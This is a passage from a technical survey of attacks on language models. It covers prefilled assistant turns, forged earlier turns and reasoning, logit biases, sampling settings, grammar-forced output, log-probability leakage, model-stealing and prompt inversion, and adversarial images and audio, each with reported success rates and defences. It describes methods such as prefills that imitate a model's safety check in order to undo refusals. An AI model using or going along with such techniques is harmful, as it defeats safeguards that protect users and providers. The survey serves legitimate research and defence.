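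Success depended heavily on the content of the prefill. Averaged over six recent models, a general statement of willingness succeeded on 19.6% of requests, while an agreement that named the topic succeeded on 47.1%. The three best strategies imitated an internal system message (73.7%), cited invented scholarly work on the topic (67.5%) or announced the instructions themselves (67.3%). Prefills with reversed words or stray symbols did badly.

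These models usually recovered from a general agreement, which complicates the shallow account. If refusal depended only on the first few tokens, any agreement should be enough. Kwon found something similar on the small Qwen model, where restoring the harm signal easily reversed a one-word agreement, but a longer, more committed opening was hard to reverse. A prefill apparently has to make the harmful answer the natural continuation, as well as occupy the place where a refusal would go.

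Larger models were no safer. Within most model families, the attack success rate with all strategies stayed about the same as the number of parameters grew, but in the Qwen3-2507 Thinking family it rose from 70% at 4 billion parameters to 78% at 30 billion and 84% at 235 billion. Struppek and colleagues conclude that susceptibility depends more on training than on size.

These percentages are a limited measure of harm because most of the requests were general and needed little reasoning, and nobody verified that the answers were correct. The researchers expect most of the answers to be correct, because the same models are usually accurate on harmless questions. That expectation is weaker for specialised weapons work, where a plausible answer can easily be wrong.

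### Reasoning models

A reasoning model writes a chain of thought before its final answer, so an attacker can choose where to put the prefill. Struppek and colleagues usually put it at the start of the reasoning. In successful attacks on DeepSeek-R1, GLM-4.7, Kimi-K2-Thinking and the Qwen3 models, the harmful material typically appeared in the reasoning, as steps or code, and the model often then refused in its final answer. The researchers count these cases as successes. This makes sense for open weights, because the person who runs the model can read everything it generates. On a hosted service that hides the reasoning, the user would see only the refusal.

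GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, resisted this fairly well, as the table shows. It usually explained briefly why the rules forbade the request and then refused. When the researchers left its reasoning empty and prefilled the final answer, every request succeeded at least once. Emptying the reasoning without a prefill raised the success rate over 115 tries from 1% to 30%. Much of this model's refusal therefore seems to depend on thinking about the request first.

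Skipping the reasoning also made the model perform worse. On a set of mathematics problems where GPT-OSS-120B normally scores 96.2%, almost every strategy lowered its score by between 10 and 54 percentage points. A prefill that imitated the model's safety check and concluded that the request was acceptable lowered it by only 4.8 points. This prefill succeeded on 92.2% of the harmful requests and drew longer answers than the general strategies did.

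On Qwen3-Next Thinking, a prefill fitted to the model's style of reasoning raised the success rate from 32.4% to 54.8%, and ending the reasoning early after the prefill raised it to 83.8%. The team did little tuning to get these results, so a low success rate against general-purpose prefills may only mean that nobody has yet written a prefill tailored to that model. Tailoring takes some knowledge of how the model normally writes, but anyone can study that if the weights are open.

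### Simple variants, optimised ones and hosted models

Dotsinski and Eustratiadis asked how much an unskilled attacker could gain from small changes. They tested three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, each of which refused more than 93% of 100 harmful prompts without an attack. They prefilled a standard agreement and two versions with trivial layout changes, and counted a prompt as broken if any of the three worked. This broke 22% of the prompts on Gemma-7B, 90% on Llama-3.1-8B and 99% on Qwen3-8B. The standard version alone broke 61% on Qwen3-8B. Qwen3-8B was also the model least likely to comply without an attack, so a high refusal rate in normal use is weak evidence of how a model will behave after a prefill.

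Their second experiment searched for a string of tokens to place at the start of the assistant's turn, using the model's gradients, which show how a small change in the input would alter the output. They call this sockpuppetting. On Llama-3.1-8B it beat the same kind of string in the user's message by up to 64 percentage points. But much of the gain came from the choice of target sentence, which differed between the two searches. When both used the same target, most of the advantage disappeared on Gemma and Llama, and only Qwen still showed a clear lead.

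The comparison of computing time is more useful to a defender. All the simple prefill tests together took about 7 hours on one A100, a data-centre graphics processor, and the longest search took about 119. On Llama and Qwen, the simple prefills did at least as well. Each figure comes from one run per prompt, and Dotsinski and Eustratiadis warn against drawing conclusions from gaps of a few points.

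Li and colleagues attacked six hosted models that accepted prefills at the time. They compared a fixed prefill with one that a second model rewrote after each failure. The table shows how often each method succeeded on 520 harmful prompts, according to a judge model.

| Hosted model | Fixed prefill (%) | Rewritten prefill (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 91 | 99 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 57 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 49 | 88 |
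| Gemini 2.0 Pro Experimental | 37 | 85 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12 | 23 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4 | 12 |

The rewritten prefill got more attempts than the fixed prefill because the loop continued until it succeeded or reached a limit. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the extra attempts rather than the wording.

The low rates on Claude need a different explanation from the low rate on Gemma-7B. Gemma often began to comply and then broke off to refuse, sometimes incoherently, which suggests that it learned to do this in training. Claude's answers to rewritten prefills often stopped after a few words. Li and colleagues suspect that an external detector was cutting them off, but they could observe only the output. If they are right, the hosted rate measures the model together with its surrounding software, not how the same weights would behave on someone's own machine. The protection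 was also incomplete, since rates on both Claude models rose above 75% when the team combined rewritten prefills with an existing attack on the prompt.

These six models are now old, and a current model such as Claude Opus 5 rejects prefills. The results for open models are less dated, because nobody can stop people from prefilling models they have already downloaded.

### Invented turns and returned reasoning

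An operator who can't prefill the next reply may still be able to invent earlier ones, because the application resends the conversation history with each call. Operators commonly use this to supply worked examples, such as two past complaints with ideal replies. An attacker can use it to make the assistant appear to have agreed to things it would have refused.

In the notation above, an invented turn changes x and leaves y empty. The chat template closes the invented turn with a marker and opens a new turn, so the model starts its reply at the point where refusal training is strongest. The invented turn may still make agreement more likely, but the attacker no longer fixes the reply's opening words. Kwon argues that a prefill does not change how the model interprets the request. That argument does not apply here, because the model processes the invented turn before it starts its reply, and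 the turn can change that interpretation.

An invented turn can also harm the operator. Suppose the lamp shop's web page keeps the conversation in the customer's browser and sends it back with each new message. A customer could then add a turn in which the assistant promises a full refund, and ask the assistant to issue it. OpenAI's Model Spec gives the assistant's earlier messages no authority, which should help, but nothing in the text the model receives shows that the promise was invented. The shop can prevent this by keeping the history on its own server.

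Earlier text can change a model's behaviour even when no single line is objectionable. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) placed up to 32 harmless biographical facts about a person before a question. Enough facts about a figure such as Hitler could lead a model to answer as that person, with matching views. The experiment varies the facts but not who appears to have stated them, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the assistant role. It still shows why a filter that checks each earlier turn separately could miss the problem.

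Reasoning that a client sends back to the API is a more sensitive case. A reasoning model that calls a tool may need its earlier thoughts when the result arrives, so the client returns them with the rest of the history. If the client could write those thoughts itself, it could insert a safety check already decided in the attacker's favour, as the tailored prefills did with GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-Next Thinking.

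Anthropic signs the reasoning of Claude Fable 5.1 to stop anyone from moving it into a different conversation, which guards against one version of placing text in the assistant's turn. In general, a server computes such a signature from the text with a secret key, so that it can later check whether anyone has altered the text. The signature does not show that the reasoning was sound, and a person who runs an open-weight model can write whatever reasoning they like.

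### Training a model to resist

If refusal training is shallow, an obvious remedy is to train the model to refuse at any point in its response, even after it has begun to comply. Dotsinski and Eustratiadis report that recent work of this kind, including by Qi and colleagues, made models significantly more robust to prefills. Gemma-7B shows this behaviour, though they can't say whether it accounts for that model's 22%. They know of no published test of these defences against a set of varied prefills or an optimised one. A single standard agreement is a poor test because the FAR.AI models often recovered from a general agreement but then failed against a more specific prefill.

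Consistency training takes another approach. It trains a model to respond in the same way to two versions of an input, one clean and one with something added. For prefills, Gautam and colleagues trained models to give, after a prefill, the reply that they would have given without one. They measured the result as

P(comply | x, prefill) − P(comply | x)

On Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-27B, this difference fell to 0.0% across 50 prefill attacks. This is the best result in these studies for a defence against prefills, but it measures only how much the prefill increases compliance with harmful requests. A model that complied with one harmful request in ten, with or without a prefill, would also score zero. The team also built its training and test prefills from the same set of requests and followed the FAR.AI study's list of strategies. It is still unclear how the trained models would handle an unfamiliar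 kind of prefill, or one fitted to them after training.

Three related methods failed. They train the model to keep its internal states the same across the two versions, whereas the method that worked trains on the words of the reply. Gautam and colleagues found that the quantity the three methods minimise became trivial for prefills. Kwon's point about the order of computation suggests that this happens because the shared text comes before the prefill, so the internal states there are already identical and the training has almost nothing to correct.

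Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, try to build redundancy into refusal. They start from the finding that a single direction in a model's internal state often controls whether it refuses. On four models, removing that direction was enough to disable refusal, and six different attacks on the prompt all weakened it, by up to 83%. They call such a mechanism "fail-open" because the model complies when one part fails, whereas with a "fail-closed" mechanism the model would still refuse.

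In the first round, their method finds a direction that controls refusal and trains the model to refuse while that direction is removed. The next round finds the new direction, removes both and trains again. A second training objective keeps the model's answers to harmless prompts close to the original ones. After a fixed number of rounds, the model has several separate ways to arrive at a refusal.

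Six prompt attacks succeeded against the trained models 1.6% of the time on average. Across the five models tested, training reduced the attacks' success rate by 90.3% to 97.3% compared with the undefended versions. The trained models complied with 88.5% of harmless prompts on average, so they were still somewhat over-cautious. These six attacks weaken the refusal direction while the model reads the request, whereas a prefill comes after the request and works by having the model continue it, so the 1.6% does not apply to prefills. Having several routes to refusal might make a model more likely to return to refusing after a forced agreement, but the 1.6% is not evidence of that.

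A provider can use filters as well as training. Dotsinski and Eustratiadis expect ordinary filters to give limited protection, because a prefill acts on the model's own output. Kwon's results suggest that this is too pessimistic about filters that read the request. A prefill doesn't change the request, so a classifier that would catch a harmful request without a prefill will also catch it with one. Kwon's probe flagged every attacked prompt and no ordinary harmless one. It was much less reliable on other material. Its average score was only 0.49 for harmful prompts in a different style, and it flagged 12% of harmless prompts that sounded dangerous. Such a filter also doesn't help when the attacker runs the model, because the attacker can leave the filter out or even edit the refusal out of the weights.

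## Logit biases, sampling settings and log probabilities

A prefill supplies the opening words of a reply. Decoding settings influence the words less directly, by changing how the server uses the network's scores to choose each token. An API that returns log probabilities, or even one that only applies a logit bias, also reveals information about those scores, which the provider may want to keep private.

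### From scores to a choice

Let z_i be the logit of token i, b_i the bias that the caller adds to it (zero for most tokens) and T the temperature. The server draws token i with probability

P(i) = exp((z_i + b_i) / T) / Σ_j exp((z_j + b_j) / T)

This function is the softmax. The exponential makes every score positive, and dividing by the sum makes the probabilities add up to 1. Some servers apply the temperature before they add the bias, which changes how strong a given bias is.

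Take three tokens, A, B and C, with logits 3, 1 and 0.

| Settings | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1, no bias | 0.84 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Temperature 1, bias of 4 on B | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.01 |
| Temperature 2, no bias | 0.63 | 0.23 | 0.14 |
| Temperature 1, top-k of 2 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0 |
| Temperature 1, top-p of 0.8 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

At temperature 1, a bias of 4 multiplies B's odds relative to every other token by e⁴, or about 55, but leaves the odds between A and C unchanged. Temperature changes all the odds. A is 7.4 times as likely as B at temperature 1 and 2.7 times as likely at temperature 2. As the temperature approaches zero, the model always picks the token with the highest score, which engineers call greedy decoding.

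Top-k and top-p remove unlikely tokens before the draw. Top-k keeps the k most probable tokens. Top-p, also called nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest group of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, so the size of the group depends on how concentrated the probabilities are. With p at 0.8, top-p keeps only A at temperature 1 but both A and B at temperature 2. *SafeDecoding* (2024) credits top-k to Fan and colleagues and top-p to Holtzman and colleagues.

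The lamp shop might use a low temperature for stock records, a higher one for product descriptions and a negative bias on a competitor's name. Its customers can't change these settings, because they control only their messages. An attack through the settings is therefore usually misuse by whoever calls the API. An intruder in the shop's code could also use a bias to favour one brand of lamp. The bias wouldn't appear in the prompt, so the shop would have to log the settings as well as the text.

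### Temperature and refusals

In 2023 Huang and colleagues reported that changing only the decoding settings could undo refusals in open models, although much of that effect came from trying many times.

Howard, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, measured how temperature affects refusals in seven newer open models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families. They gave each model 2,650 prompts with greedy decoding, then retried the refused ones at temperature 2, cutting off the least likely tokens to keep the text coherent. On average, a single draw produced another refusal for 91.9% of these prompts. Over ten draws, between 14.5% and 38.2% of the refused prompts, depending on the model, got at least one coherent reply that wasn't a refusal.

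These figures are not attack success rates, because about half of the 2,650 prompts are ones that a model ought to answer, and answering one of those after first refusing it does no harm. Howard and colleagues also followed prompts that the model had refused under greedy decoding, so preservation starts at 100% and randomness can only lower it.

Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, tracked every prompt regardless of the model's first response and got a different result. Four open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters responded to 876 harmful prompts five times at each of four temperatures between 0 and 1. Full compliance was lowest at temperature 1, at 3.0%. Larsen suspects that replies at that temperature were sometimes too incoherent to count as help. Another possible reason is that a flatter distribution also leads a model to sometimes refuse harmful prompts it would normally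 answer.

Consistency fell at the higher temperature. On Llama 3.1 8B, the share of prompts whose label changed between refusal, partial help and compliance across the five draws rose from 5.1% at temperature 0 to 23.6% at temperature 1. The few changes at temperature 0 probably come from small rounding differences between runs and from an inconsistent judge. Requests for copyrighted text were by far the least stable, and prompts with obviously harmful words were more stable. Much of the inconsistency therefore involves requests where the rules are unclear.

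Within the usual range, a higher temperature doesn't seem to make a model more compliant on average, but it makes the replies more varied. This helps someone who can sample many replies and keep the worst.

The choice between top-k and top-p also affects which harmful replies a model can produce. *Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing* (2025) reports an automated search for harmful replies that a given setting allows. On Llama 3.1 8B, the search succeeded on more than 90% of requests at every value of k tested, and on notably fewer with top-p. If a refusal token has a probability of 0.97, a top-p of 0.9 leaves only that token to sample, whereas a top-k of 5 keeps four others, however unlikely they are. A search can select those tokens deliberately, but random sampling would rarely do so. The results therefore show that harmful replies are possible, but the 90% success rate is a poor guide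 to how often ordinary users would get one.

Howard and colleagues also propose a defence. The server first decodes a few tokens greedily and compares them with a list of known refusal openings. If they match, the server finishes the reply greedily and returns it. Otherwise it discards those tokens and samples at the temperature the caller chose. This raised the share of refusals preserved at temperature 2 from 91.9% to 98.3% and added 2.2% to 4.3% to the typical response time for other prompts. The defence can't produce a refusal when the model wouldn't refuse under greedy decoding, and someone who runs open weights can leave it out.

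### Repeated sampling

A model that fails on 1% of draws has a 63% chance of failing at least once in 100 independent draws. An attacker can make repeated draws with a button that regenerates the reply, without changing any settings.

The 63% assumes that every request has the same 1% failure rate. If a model instead always failed on one request in a hundred and never on the others, its average rate would still be 1%, but 100 draws per request would break only 1% of the requests. Real models seem to lie in between. Howard and colleagues found that 8.1% of refusals were lost per draw. If every refused prompt were equally fragile, that would come to 57% over ten draws, but even their worst model reached only 38.2%. Part of the gap arises because the 8.1% includes incoherent replies. An attacker with one particular request in mind therefore learns little from an average failure rate.

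Best-of-N jailbreaking, which Hughes and colleagues described in 2024 for text, images and audio, makes small random changes to the request between attempts. The success rate grows predictably with the number of attempts, according to Howard and colleagues' summary. Always decoding refusals greedily does not fully defend against this, because the server will give an identical request the same refusal each time but may comply with a slightly altered one.

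An attacker who repeats a request has to pay for the attempts and check the replies, and a provider that monitors for abuse can easily spot hundreds of near-identical requests from one account. If the attacker runs the model on their own hardware, no provider is monitoring the requests, and generating a hundred replies costs little.

Testing a prompt only once can also give a misleading result. Larsen found that, for Llama 3.1 8B, the label from a single response matched the label from many responses 98.7% of the time under greedy decoding and 90.3% at temperature 1. Larsen recommends drawing more samples per prompt at higher temperatures. A developer should also test at the temperature customers will use, because a greedy test misses failures that appear only with sampling.

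### Biases against refusals

A bias gives the caller much finer control than temperature does. Refusals start in a small number of predictable ways, which is why Howard and colleagues can recognise one after a few tokens. This also lets a caller target refusals with a bias. A strongly negative bias on a token reduces its probability almost to zero, and the softmax redistributes the lost probability among the other tokens in proportion to their existing probabilities. If A in the example above were the start of a refusal, removing it would leave B at 0.73 and C at 0.27.

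Refusal training doesn't prevent this, because the bias overrides the probabilities that the training produced. The output depends on which tokens are left. The model may refuse using different words or produce nonsense.

*JULI* (Wang, Hu and Wagner, 2025) used a small neural network to choose the biases. At each position, the network takes the target model's log probabilities as input and computes an adjustment for every token. The method relies on the observation that aligned models still rank harmful answers highly when they refuse to give them. In tests of several models on 100 harmful question-and-answer pairs, more than 85% of the answer tokens were among the model's five most likely tokens at that position.

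The small network doesn't seem to supply the harmful knowledge itself, since Wang and colleagues got gibberish when they generated text from its output alone. In the replies they analysed, the adjustments were large at only a few positions, typically the beginnings of sentences, and small elsewhere. This fits the evidence from prefills, where a few words of agreement at the start were often enough for the model to continue.

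The attack on Google's Gemini 2.5 models used only the five log probabilities that the API returned for each position, not the API's own bias setting. The researchers applied the biases on their own machine, chose a token and sent the partial reply back for the model to continue. A provider can therefore stop this version by withholding log probabilities or rejecting prefills.

A judge model rated the replies of Gemini 2.5 Pro at 1.02 out of 5 for harmfulness without an attack and 4.19 with this one. Wang and colleagues warn that such ratings are often too high, because judge models give high scores to replies that merely agree to help or that ramble. On their stricter scale, which gives higher scores for useful information, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 3.19 with this attack, against 1.38 with the best rival method. The smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 1.74 against 1.33. Scores on the stricter scale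 agreed better with hand grading of 120 replies, but two of the researchers did that grading. The scores are averages of severity, so they can't be compared with a percentage of successful attacks.

How well an attack works depends heavily on how much the attacker can see. Wang and colleagues also attacked a version of Llama 3 8B trained with circuit breakers, a defence that interrupts the model's internal processing when it starts to produce harmful content. On the stricter scale, the model scored 0.41 without an attack, 0.75 when the attacker saw five log probabilities per position, and 2.35 when the attacker had the weights.

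Biases can also protect a model. *SafeDecoding* compares the model with a safety-tuned version of itself during the first few tokens and raises the probability of tokens that begin a safety disclaimer. The provider has to run this on its own server, after applying any bias from the caller, or the caller's bias could cancel it.

### Output that must fit a grammar

Operators often need replies that another program can read. Constrained decoding guarantees the format by giving the server a grammar, a formal description of every permitted output. Before sampling each token, the server finds which tokens the grammar allows next and sets the logits of all the others to minus infinity. Since exp(−∞) is 0, the model can't produce them. *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (2024) describes constraints on structure, such as a JSON schema (a description of which fields a record must have), and on vocabulary,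 such as particular words that must appear.

Suppose the lamp shop has the model sort complaints into "damage", "delay" and "wrong item", with no other output allowed. A customer writes that her lamp gave her an electric shock. The model has to pick one of the three labels, however badly they fit. A grammar can exclude a refusal in the same way, simply because the operator forgot to permit one. The shop can solve its problem by adding a "none of these" label.

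Constraints can also degrade ordinary answers. According to the survey, a grammar may force a token boundary where the tokenizer wouldn't normally put one, and the model then behaves oddly because such sequences were rare in its training data. Researchers call a method minimally invasive if it still allows every valid output that the model could produce without the constraint.

A schema can require fixed text as well as fields for the model to fill in. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Grammar Guides the Attack*, used fixed text to force words of their choosing into the reply while the user's message stayed harmless. The model then continued from those words in the open fields. A schema therefore acts as a prefill, and it may be available on a service that rejects prefills.

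Older hosted models were far more likely to answer harmful requests placed in the schema. GPT-4o answered 1.2% of one set of 520 harmful requests when the team asked directly and 100% when the schema contained the request. A filter that checked the schema reduced this to 3.4%. A more elaborate version of the attack succeeded on an average of 94.3% of requests to GPT-5 and 99.5% of requests to Gemini 2.5 Pro across five sets. It still succeeded on 75.8% of requests to GPT-4o when a filter checked the message and the schema together. GPT-4o also judged the responses, so the exact percentages depend on how it classified them, but no plausible judging error would explain a rise from 1.2% to 100%.

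Zhang and colleagues argue that safety training alone can't stop such attacks, because the server imposes the forced text after the network has computed its scores. Training can't prevent the forced text, but it could make the model more likely to break off and refuse where the schema lets it write freely, as some models do after a prefill. A provider can also limit how much fixed text a schema may contain.

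The operator normally controls the schema, so this counts as misuse. It could become a hijack if an agent takes its schema from an outside service. For example, a shop that connects its assistant to a courier's booking tool might pass on whatever format the courier's software specifies, so the schema deserves as much suspicion as the courier's note.

### What log probabilities reveal

Some APIs return the log probabilities of the most likely tokens at each position. An operator can use them to estimate the model's confidence in its output. The lamp shop might send a complaint to an employee whenever the chosen label had a probability below 0.6.

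The log probability of a token is its logit minus a number that is the same for every token:

log P(i) = z_i − log Σ_j exp(z_j)

For A, B and C at temperature 1 without a bias, the log probabilities are −0.17, −2.17 and −3.17. The gaps between them are 2 and 1, the same as between the logits 3, 1 and 0. Logits of 13, 11 and 10 would give the same log probabilities, so a caller who sees log probabilities learns how far apart the logits are but, in exact arithmetic, nothing about their overall level.

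A caller who can set biases can work out the log probability of any token, even if only the top few are returned, because a bias can bring any token into the top few. With the bias of 4 on B, for instance, the log probabilities of A and B become −2.13 and −0.13. B's is now 2 higher than A's, so without the bias B's logit must be 2 below A's.

Logit biases can reveal the differences between tokens' logits even when an API returns only text. *Language Model Inversion* (Morris, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) describes a search for the smallest bias that makes a given token win under greedy decoding. If a token loses with a bias of 1.9 and wins with 2.1, its original logit is about 2 below the top token's. Repeating this for the whole vocabulary takes roughly one call per token for each bit of precision, so recovering a single distribution over 32,000 tokens at 16 bits takes about half a million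 calls.

### Finding the model's hidden width

The gaps between logits reveal something about the network itself. Just before it scores the vocabulary, a language model represents the text so far as a list of h numbers, its hidden vector. The length h is the model's hidden width. The last layer multiplies this vector by a fixed matrix W, which has one row for each of the l tokens in the vocabulary:

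z = W · (hidden vector)

The width h is far smaller than the vocabulary size l. The original LLaMA models had widths between 4,096 and 8,192 and a vocabulary of 32,000. So although each logit vector contains l numbers, the model computes it from a vector of only h numbers.

A toy model with a width of 2 and four tokens shows the consequence.

| Token | Row of W | Logit for hidden vector (1, 2) | Logit for (3, 1) | Logit for (4, 3) |
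|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | (1, 1) | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| 4 | (2, −1) | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The last column is the sum of the two before it, because (4, 3) is the sum of (1, 2) and (3, 1). Any other hidden vector is also some combination of (1, 2) and (3, 1), and its logits are the same combination of their logits. Someone who sees only the logits will find just two independent vectors, however many prompts they try, and can infer that the width is 2. On a real model, the caller collects somewhat more than h logit vectors and counts how many are independent. Rounding errors make the count slightly inexact, but the singular values of the collected vectors drop sharply after the h-th.

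Carlini, Paleka and colleagues did this to five OpenAI models, with the company's permission, in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024). OpenAI confirmed every width they found. The table gives their costs in API fees.

| Model | Hidden width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
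| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Not published | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Not published | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

The attacker can also use these logit vectors to recover the matrix W, but only as W·G, where G is an unknown invertible h × h matrix. More queries can't identify G, because replacing W with W·G and multiplying the hidden vector by G⁻¹ leaves the logits unchanged for any such G. After the researchers corrected for G, the layers they recovered from ada and babbage matched the real ones almost exactly.

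The stolen layer is a small part of a model. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, it is a 32,000 by 4,096 matrix of about 131 million numbers, or 2% of the total. Nobody can run a copy of the model from it. Its width helps a competitor guess the model's size, and Carlini and colleagues think the layer might make other attacks easier, but they saw no immediate practical consequence and no obvious way to reach the nonlinear layers underneath. They leave open whether the theft is any worse than distillation, in which someone trains their own model to imitate the target's answers.

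After Carlini and colleagues warned them, OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs to prevent the attack or make it more expensive. A provider can remove the logit bias or replace it with a list of tokens that the model must not produce, which covers some of the legitimate uses. It can also refuse requests that combine a logit bias with log probabilities. Carlini and colleagues estimate that the attack is ten times as expensive without that combination, so this measure discourages attackers but does not prevent the attack. Adding noise to the logits would prevent it but make the answers somewhat worse.

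### Recovering a hidden prompt

Log probabilities also contain information about the preceding text. Morris and colleagues replaced one word in a passage with a synonym and compared the model's predictions for later tokens. The most likely tokens hardly changed, but small differences persisted in the probabilities of unlikely ones, even far from the altered word.

They then trained a second model to reconstruct the prompt from a full set of next-token probabilities. On held-out prompts for Llama-2 7B, it recovered 27% exactly and scored 78 out of 100 for getting the individual tokens right. For the chat version, it recovered 23% exactly, while none of 20 handwritten requests to reveal the prompt produced an exact copy.

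The method does badly with names. It reconstructed a question about John Steinbeck's *Of Mice and Men* as one about J. D. Salinger's *The Catcher in the Rye*, though it kept the sentence structure. It also did worse on unfamiliar kinds of prompt, and exactly recovered between 6% and 7% of a set of requests collected for safety training. The attacker also needs nearly the whole probability distribution, so the five or twenty log probabilities that an API typically returns are not enough unless a bias setting lets the attacker reconstruct the rest.

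Inversion is a minor threat to the lamp shop. The experiments used prompts of at most 64 tokens, far shorter than many commercial system prompts, and an attacker can sometimes get a long prompt just by asking. Inversion matters more where a model has been trained not to recite its instructions. The attack doesn't require the model to recite them, so a provider can't prevent it through training. Morris and colleagues recommend returning only text and fixing the temperature at zero. The provider would also have to withhold the logit bias, because the researchers' search recovers the probabilities from temperature-zero text when a bias is available.

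### A leak through rounding

With exact arithmetic, an outside caller could not determine the overall level of the logits. *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition* (Chen and Gong, 2026) shows that rounding can reveal this level, even to a caller who sees only which token scores highest.

A computer stores a number to a fixed count of significant digits, so the numbers it can store are further apart when they are large. For example, a server that keeps three significant digits can store 99.3 and 99.0 as different numbers, but above 100 it can store only whole numbers, so 100.3 becomes 100. The logits for two tokens on this server could be (98, 97) or (97, 96), and both pairs give the same probabilities because the difference is 1 in each. The caller then adds 2 to the first token's logit and 3.3 to the second's.

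| Original logits | Exact sums | Sums after rounding | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| (98, 97) | 100 and 100.3 | 100 and 100 | A tie, which this server gives to the first token |
| (97, 96) | 99 and 99.3 | 99.0 and 99.3 | The second token |

Rounding makes the winner depend on the level of the logits, whereas without it the second token would win both times. Real servers use binary numbers with about seven significant decimal digits, and the spacing between these numbers doubles at every power of two, but rounding has the same effect. The caller can choose biases that push the scores across such a boundary and so narrow down the level step by step.

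Chen and Gong prove that a caller can recover two logits exactly, along with the server's rule for breaking ties, in at most 52 queries. They assume that the server decodes greedily, adds each bias in a single rounded step and breaks ties in a fixed order. They also assume that the logits are identical each time the caller repeats the request, and that the caller knows a range that contains the logits.

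The researchers tested the method on 11 open models of up to 4 billion parameters. They also ran Qwen3-0.6B on their own machines with three widely used serving programs, vLLM, SGLang and llama.cpp. In these tests they searched more than one range, so the caller didn't need to know the right one beforehand. This version recovered the logits for all 128 test inputs on each program, averaging about 119 calls per input.

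Logits would probably be harder to recover from a busy commercial service. Servers process requests in batches, and batch size slightly changes how the arithmetic rounds. Chen and Gong repeated their recovery on two small models at two batch sizes. It succeeded every time, but 15 of the 16 recovered pairs of logits differed between the two sizes. A caller who can't control the batch may therefore be trying to recover values that change between requests. Chen and Gong did not test a commercial API.

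Even a fully successful attack adds only one number per request, the common level, to the gaps between scores, which the attacker must already have found by other means. With that number, Chen and Gong recovered the whole last layer of a tiny model, with 512 tokens and a width of 64, up to the unknown matrix G. The attacker learns about the model's scores for their own requests and gets no access to anyone else's text. Knowing the level doesn't help to undo a refusal either, because it has no effect on the probabilities.

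A simple fix is for the server to subtract the highest logit from every logit before it adds any bias. Then (98, 97) and (97, 96) both become (0, −1), and no one can distinguish them by choosing biases. In Chen and Gong's tests, this removed every difference they had been able to detect and, with the random biases they tried, did not change which token was chosen.

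## Image and audio inputs

When a customer sends a photo of a cracked lamp with a complaint, the photo joins the same sequence as the complaint and the company's returns policy. Text enters the network as tokens from a fixed vocabulary, but images and audio enter as vectors that can take almost any value. An attacker who has the model's weights can therefore control an image or recording much more finely than text.

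### How a picture or a sound joins the sequence

The tokenizer converts "lamp" into a number, and the network looks up that number in a table to get the token's embedding, a list of several thousand values. A token has the same embedding wherever it appears, so a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 100,000 token embeddings.

An image encoder converts a photo into vectors, because the language model's embedding table has no entry for a photo. The software first resizes the photo to dimensions the encoder accepts, and the encoder cuts it into square patches. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels with patches 16 pixels wide gives 14 × 14 = 196 patches, each with 768 colour values. The encoder turns each patch into a vector and mixes information between patches, so the vector for a patch showing a crack in a lamp also reflects the lamp around it. A smaller network, the projector, then converts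 these vectors to the length of the language model's embeddings.

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, describe this design in LLaVA and Mini GPT-4, two early open models. The builders of each took an existing language model and an encoder from the CLIP family, which learns to match pictures with captions, and trained a projector to connect them. If e(t) is the embedding of token t, E the encoder and W the projector, the language model receives

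e(t₁), …, e(t_m), W(E(image)₁), …, W(E(image)_n), e(t_{m+1}), …

The vectors in the middle, called soft tokens, occupy positions in the sequence as words do, but they don't have to match any row of the table. Some models instead feed the visual information into the language model's inner layers, and others learn from pictures and text together from the start.

Audio is processed in a similar way. A speech recording is a list of air-pressure readings, commonly 16,000 per second. The software typically divides it into short overlapping windows and measures how much energy each contains at each frequency. An audio encoder turns these measurements into a series of vectors, and a projector converts them into a form the language model can use. Tone, pauses and background noise can therefore influence the reply along with the words. If a product transcribes speech first and passes on only the transcript,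 the language model receives text without these other features of the recording.

### Why pixels are easier to adjust than words

To attack a model through a picture, an attacker chooses an output, such as the opening of a harmful answer, and defines a loss L that falls as that output becomes more probable. The gradient of L gives, for every colour value in the picture, the effect of raising it slightly. Someone with the weights can calculate this gradient because every step from the pixels to the logits is a smooth function, or close to one. A program then moves each value a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats:

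x ← x − α · sign(∇ₓL), while keeping |x − x₀| ≤ ε for every value

Here x₀ is the original picture, α the size of a step and ε the largest change allowed to any value.

Text can't be changed in such small steps. A slightly altered embedding doesn't correspond to any token, so the attacker has to replace whole tokens, and the gradient is poor at predicting the effect of a change that large. An image's colour values have to be whole numbers, usually from 0 to 255, but rounding them loses very little.

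A picture also has far more values to adjust. According to Anthropic's migration guide, Claude Opus 4.7 and later models accept images of up to 3.75 megapixels. With three colour values per pixel, that is about 11 million adjustable numbers. If changing one of them by a single level shifted a logit by 0.00001, and the effects added up, changing each in the direction that raises the logit would increase it by about 110, although no single pixel would look different. Real networks aren't linear, so the true shift would be smaller, but many tiny changes can still have a large combined effect. Ten seconds of speech sampled 16,000 times per second has 160,000 adjustable values.

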